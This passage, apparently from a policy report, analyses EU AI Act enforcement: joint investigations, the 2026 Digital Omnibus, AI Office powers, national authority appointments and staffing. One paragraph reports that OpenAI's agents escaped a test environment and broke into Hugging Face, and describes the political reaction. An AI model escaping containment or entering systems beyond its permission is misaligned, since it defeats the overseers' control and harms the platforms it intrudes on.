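Under Article 74, national authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations of categories of high-risk AI systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office must help coordinate these investigations, and the AI Board may help only if the authorities concerned agree.

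A joint investigation could work well for recruitment software. One authority might examine the provider's training data, which the Act entitles it to see, while others check how employers in their countries have set up the software. They would not each have to ask the provider for the same documents. But the Act does not provide for a joint decision at the end, so each authority still has to use its own powers. Authorities can also decline to join, since the Act only allows others to "propose" an investigation.

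Article 74 is also rather narrow, because it refers to categories of system "found to present" a serious risk, although one purpose of a joint investigation is to discover whether companies are breaking the rules. On a strict reading, authorities would need to establish the risk before the AI Office could support a joint investigation into it. On a looser reading, strong evidence from one or two countries would be enough.

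The provision also doesn't mention prohibited practices. The nudification app would fall outside it unless the app also belonged to a high-risk category, even though its harm may be more obvious than that of most high-risk systems. Spain, Italy and Poland could probably still cooperate under the 2019 regulation, which applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*). But the three authorities couldn't rely on Article 74 to oblige the AI Office to help.

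### Whether there are too many bodies

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises mainly on general-purpose AI and can warn the AI Office about serious risks from particular models. The Board, the forum and the panel all advise the Commission, and both the Board and the AI Office help national authorities coordinate. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) see redundancies in this arrangement and want to streamline it.

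They prefer a hybrid design for the EU level, in which a Commission department would handle AI policy and one or more EU agencies would work closely with it but at arm's length. They think this would balance Commission control against agency independence. The present arrangement is closer to the centralised model in their comparison, since the AI Office is part of the Commission.

Novelli and colleagues favour a national "competence centre" inside an existing regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists would work on cases together. A new agency could recruit AI specialists but would take a long time to set up and might know little about particular industries. An existing regulator would have that knowledge but might focus too much on its own sector. They suggest that Germany could place the centre within its financial regulator or its network regulator.

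According to research on how administrations at different levels work together, when national governments give tasks to specialised agencies rather than ministries, those agencies tend to form direct links with their EU counterparts, and countries apply EU rules more uniformly. If this also holds for AI, the choice of national authority could affect coordination as much as the number of committees in Brussels.

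There is a reasonable case for keeping the EU bodies separate, mostly because of who sits in them. Board members represent governments. The forum includes companies with a commercial interest in the advice, while members of the scientific panel are supposed to be independent. Merging the forum with the panel would save some meetings, but companies could then join discussions on whether to issue a warning about their own models. Inspectors also need somewhere to discuss unfinished cases in confidence.

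The sub-groups look like a better place to cut. Portugal lists five organisations for seven sub-groups, including the central bank, the criminal police and the communications regulator, which covers both transparency and market surveillance. A small country with few AI specialists has to send them to these meetings or leave its seat empty. Merging sub-groups that do similar work, or closing those that have finished their task, would free some of these specialists to inspect AI systems.

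## 2026: amended rules and the first months of enforcement

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the remaining parts of the AI Act began to apply. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems and delayed the high-risk rules, which will probably account for most of the national authorities' work.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

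Some companies develop a general-purpose AI model and also sell products that run on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under the amended Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against the provider of such a product. According to Digital Policy Alert, the original version covered systems where the same provider had developed both the model and the system. The new wording also covers companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the app in another.

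The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission decides which services count as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

Lawmakers left some systems with national authorities even where one company makes both the model and the system. These exceptions are AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. According to the recitals, specialist authorities already supervise some of these areas. The exceptions don't cover AI in very large platforms.

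The AI Office's sole responsibility usually covers the provider but not its customers. Suppose a model developer sells its own recruitment software to an employer in Finland, and rejected applicants complain of discrimination. The AI Office would examine the software, while the Finnish authority would examine how the employer had set it up and used it. If the software and the employer's use of it together caused the discrimination, neither authority could deal with the whole case alone.

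*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The AI Office would have supervised ChatGPT under the AI Act anyway, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product, but the designation means that the Commission also supervises it under the Digital Services Act. The Omnibus recitals treat the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act as the starting point for assessing the AI. Under the recitals, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

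Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. That would be sensible, but the consent rule could hinder it if one team found something the company didn't want the other to know.

### Asking the AI Office to act

A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the request must name the provider, describe the facts and the provisions it may have broken, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact for the AI Act.

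The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, explain why. If it goes ahead, it must keep the contact point informed about major developments. Four months is long compared with the 30 days authorities have to answer each other's requests for information under the 2019 regulation. The amendment sets no time limit for the investigation that follows and names nobody who could overrule a refusal.

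A second provision, Article 75a, lets an authority send a request when it merely "has reason to suspect" a breach, but the article doesn't mention the four-month deadline. An authority with only a few complaints and no test results could therefore write to the Office, but it might not be entitled to a reply within four months.

Once the Office takes a case, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The Office can impose fines, as well as daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores certain orders. It can also recover from the company the full cost of its work on a breach.

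The national authorities still have a lot to do in these cases. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the Office get in, with the police if necessary. The Office can also ask an authority to inspect a company on its behalf. The Office must notify a country's authority before banning or restricting a system there, but doesn't need its consent.

### More access for fundamental rights bodies

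Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar organisations now request information about AI systems from the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide what they need for their work without undue delay, and must obtain it from the company if necessary. The authority and these organisations must now also help each other.

The earlier rules limited this access to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, whereas the new text covers any information or documentation that authorities create or hold under the Act. An equality body could therefore ask about a banned emotion recognition system as well as recruitment software. It also keeps any power it has under other laws to question a company directly.

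That last point matters because some countries have no market surveillance authority to ask. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website about the Act, all 27 member states had named their fundamental rights bodies by June 2026, but six had not appointed any authority to enforce the Act. Austria, one of the six, had 19 fundamental rights bodies on the Commission's list.

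### What authorities can enforce now

The postponement covers the high-risk requirements but leaves national authorities with several other rules to enforce.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI content | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generators already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
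| Prohibitions on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). These rules give inspectors something fairly easy to check. For example, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and show them matching advertisements. The shop must put up a clear notice, and an inspector can see whether it has done so without access to the software. Fines for breaking the labelling rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

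Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the Omnibus they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. An authority could probably act against a company that did nothing, but probably not against one that offered a poor training course.

EU lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk requirements mainly because technical standards were late and some governments had missed their deadline for setting up national authorities. The delay gives the authorities time to recruit and train inspectors before the most demanding rules apply.

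Many high-risk systems already on the market will remain outside the requirements after these dates, unless their providers significantly change the design. According to the recitals, a single unit sold before the requirements apply also exempts later units of the same type and model, which gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. For recruitment software that changes every month, inspectors will have to decide which update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

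The Act largely no longer applies to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028, so the authorities that inspect industrial robots will mostly work under that law.

### What the Board and the forum have done

The AI Board and the advisory forum both met in the autumn and dealt mostly with policy or their own organisation. The forum had first met on 19 June. The table separates decisions from discussion. It is based on The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) for September and two European Commission summaries for November, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* and *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

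| Meeting | Decisions | Discussion of enforcement and future work |
|---|---|---|
| Board, 17 September | None reported | Cooperation in market surveillance; lending national inspectors to the European Data Protection Supervisor; the Board's own structure |
| Forum, 16 November | Elected two co-chairs; adopted rules of procedure | AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice |
| Board, 18 November | Endorsed new rules of procedure | National experience with appointing authorities and dealing with prohibited practices |

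The forum's co-chairs will serve for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes represents the commercial members and is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics.

Under its new rules, the Board will elect its chair for a two-year term. Until now the chair has followed the presidency of the Council of the EU, which passes to another country every six months. Cyprus chaired in March, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), and Ireland in September and November. A chair serving two years could follow a project such as a joint investigation from start to finish. The Board expects to hold its first meeting under the new rules in early March 2027.

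The proposal to lend inspectors is less obviously helpful. National authorities would temporarily send staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces the AI Act within the EU's own institutions. These staff would learn from colleagues from other countries, but authorities that have only just begun to hire AI specialists may not want to send them to Brussels.

None of these accounts mentions a joint investigation or other joint enforcement action. The European Commission lists six documents that the Board has endorsed since 2024, none of which concerns an individual case. The absence of joint cases isn't very surprising, because the joint investigations in Article 74 concern high-risk systems, whose main requirements don't apply yet. National inspectors may also be comparing cases in the Board's market surveillance sub-group, which meets in private.

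### Which countries have appointed their authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. In the latest full count, from 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine had appointed both. Another 12 had appointed only one, announced a choice or proposed a law, and six had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

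Germany was among the 12 but has since passed its law, which would bring the total to at least ten. Poland's lower house had also passed a bill by then, which was pending in the upper house.

Denmark's place among the nine is uncertain. The institute includes it because a 2025 law names three authorities there, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to file complaints. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law doesn't cover the rules that began to apply in August 2026.

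**Ireland** spread the work across existing regulators. In September 2025 it named about 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act, Euronews reported. The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment became the single point of contact, and a new National AI Office was due to take over by August 2026. This approach was quick and each regulator already knew its sector, but the 15 or so bodies need a lot of coordination among themselves before they can work with authorities abroad.

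**Germany** took much longer and gave most of the work to one authority. Its law came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. The Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, is now responsible for market surveillance and is the central body for complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. It may share this work with other authorities. In *Market surveillance*, a page that predates the law, the Bundesnetzagentur expected the authorities for products such as medical devices to handle the AI in them as well.

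TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a July press release from the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomes the authority's central role and calls for Germany to build up supervisory capacity quickly. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in strict enforcement, but the request is reasonable because the authority received its powers only four days before the August rules began to apply.

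Missing authorities also cause problems for other countries. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight countries in April 2026, and three of those were still awaiting a final national decision. Finland, Denmark, Hungary and Malta were not on the list, although the institute counts all four among the nine, so a Spanish inspector would have had to look elsewhere for a Finnish counterpart. A country without a contact point also has no official way to ask the AI Office to open a case.

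The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority. Doing so would be slightly awkward, because the Commission accepted national delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

### Staffing and the pace of enforcement

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026. By the autumn it had about 40. These figures exclude the rest of the AI Office and all national inspectors, so they are not the total number of people who enforce the AI Act in Europe. They also give little indication of how many people will supervise the AI systems whose oversight the Omnibus moved to Brussels.

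Eight think tanks want the Commission to raise the number of officials to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. The article predicts that until then the Office will mostly act on complaints rather than carry out systematic checks. That seems likely, since the Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on other firms' models and for whistleblowers. These at least let it learn about problems without searching for them.

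The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, and according to its recitals, the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Omnibus gives no figures and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure.

Much of the criticism followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

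Part of the difficulty is that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which more staff would not have changed.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and several researchers, urge EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow if necessary.

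These cases concern models, which the AI Office supervises without the national authorities, so they are weak evidence about market surveillance of AI systems. They are relevant to the Omnibus, though, because an Office busy with escaped agents may take the full four months to answer a national authority's question about a chatbot.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission also plans to revise the 2019 regulation, following an evaluation, as part of the European Product Act. In November 2026, a consumer group's website still described the proposal as upcoming, so the Commission had apparently not adopted it. The Parliament and the national governments would have to agree to any proposal.

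Orgalim, the technology industry association, wants an EU market surveillance authority. A draft reported in September 2026 also provided for centralised enforcement. The European Economic and Social Committee, which gives employers, workers and other groups a say in EU lawmaking, has asked for the revision to address AI.

The Network can only make recommendations, which is a good argument for an EU authority. After the joint test of swings, the national authorities each decided separately, whereas an EU authority could have made one decision for each product. It could also deal directly with a large online marketplace instead of leaving each country to send its own orders.

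The case for keeping enforcement national is mostly practical. Somebody has to visit the warehouse in Malmö, read warnings in Swedish and appear before a Swedish court if the importer objects. National inspectors also know which local traders have caused trouble before. A new EU authority would have to hire staff, quite possibly from national authorities that already have too few. If it set the wrong priorities, all 27 countries would be affected.

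The amended AI Act offers some support for both sides of the debate over an EU authority for products. Lawmakers centralised supervision where a small number of large companies sell similar software everywhere, which seems the right place to start. But they also gave the AI Office the right to call on national authorities for inspections, because it has no local offices. Toys and electrical goods come from thousands of small importers, so an EU authority for products would need even more local help. It would probably work best if it handled online marketplaces and disputes between countries, and left ordinary inspections to national authorities.

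The revision matters for AI even if it never mentions AI, because the 2019 regulation also applies to AI systems. If lawmakers create an EU authority for products, they will also have to decide whether that authority, the AI Office or the national toy inspectors should supervise a talking toy built on a general-purpose model. Under the current rules, national authorities supervise such toys.
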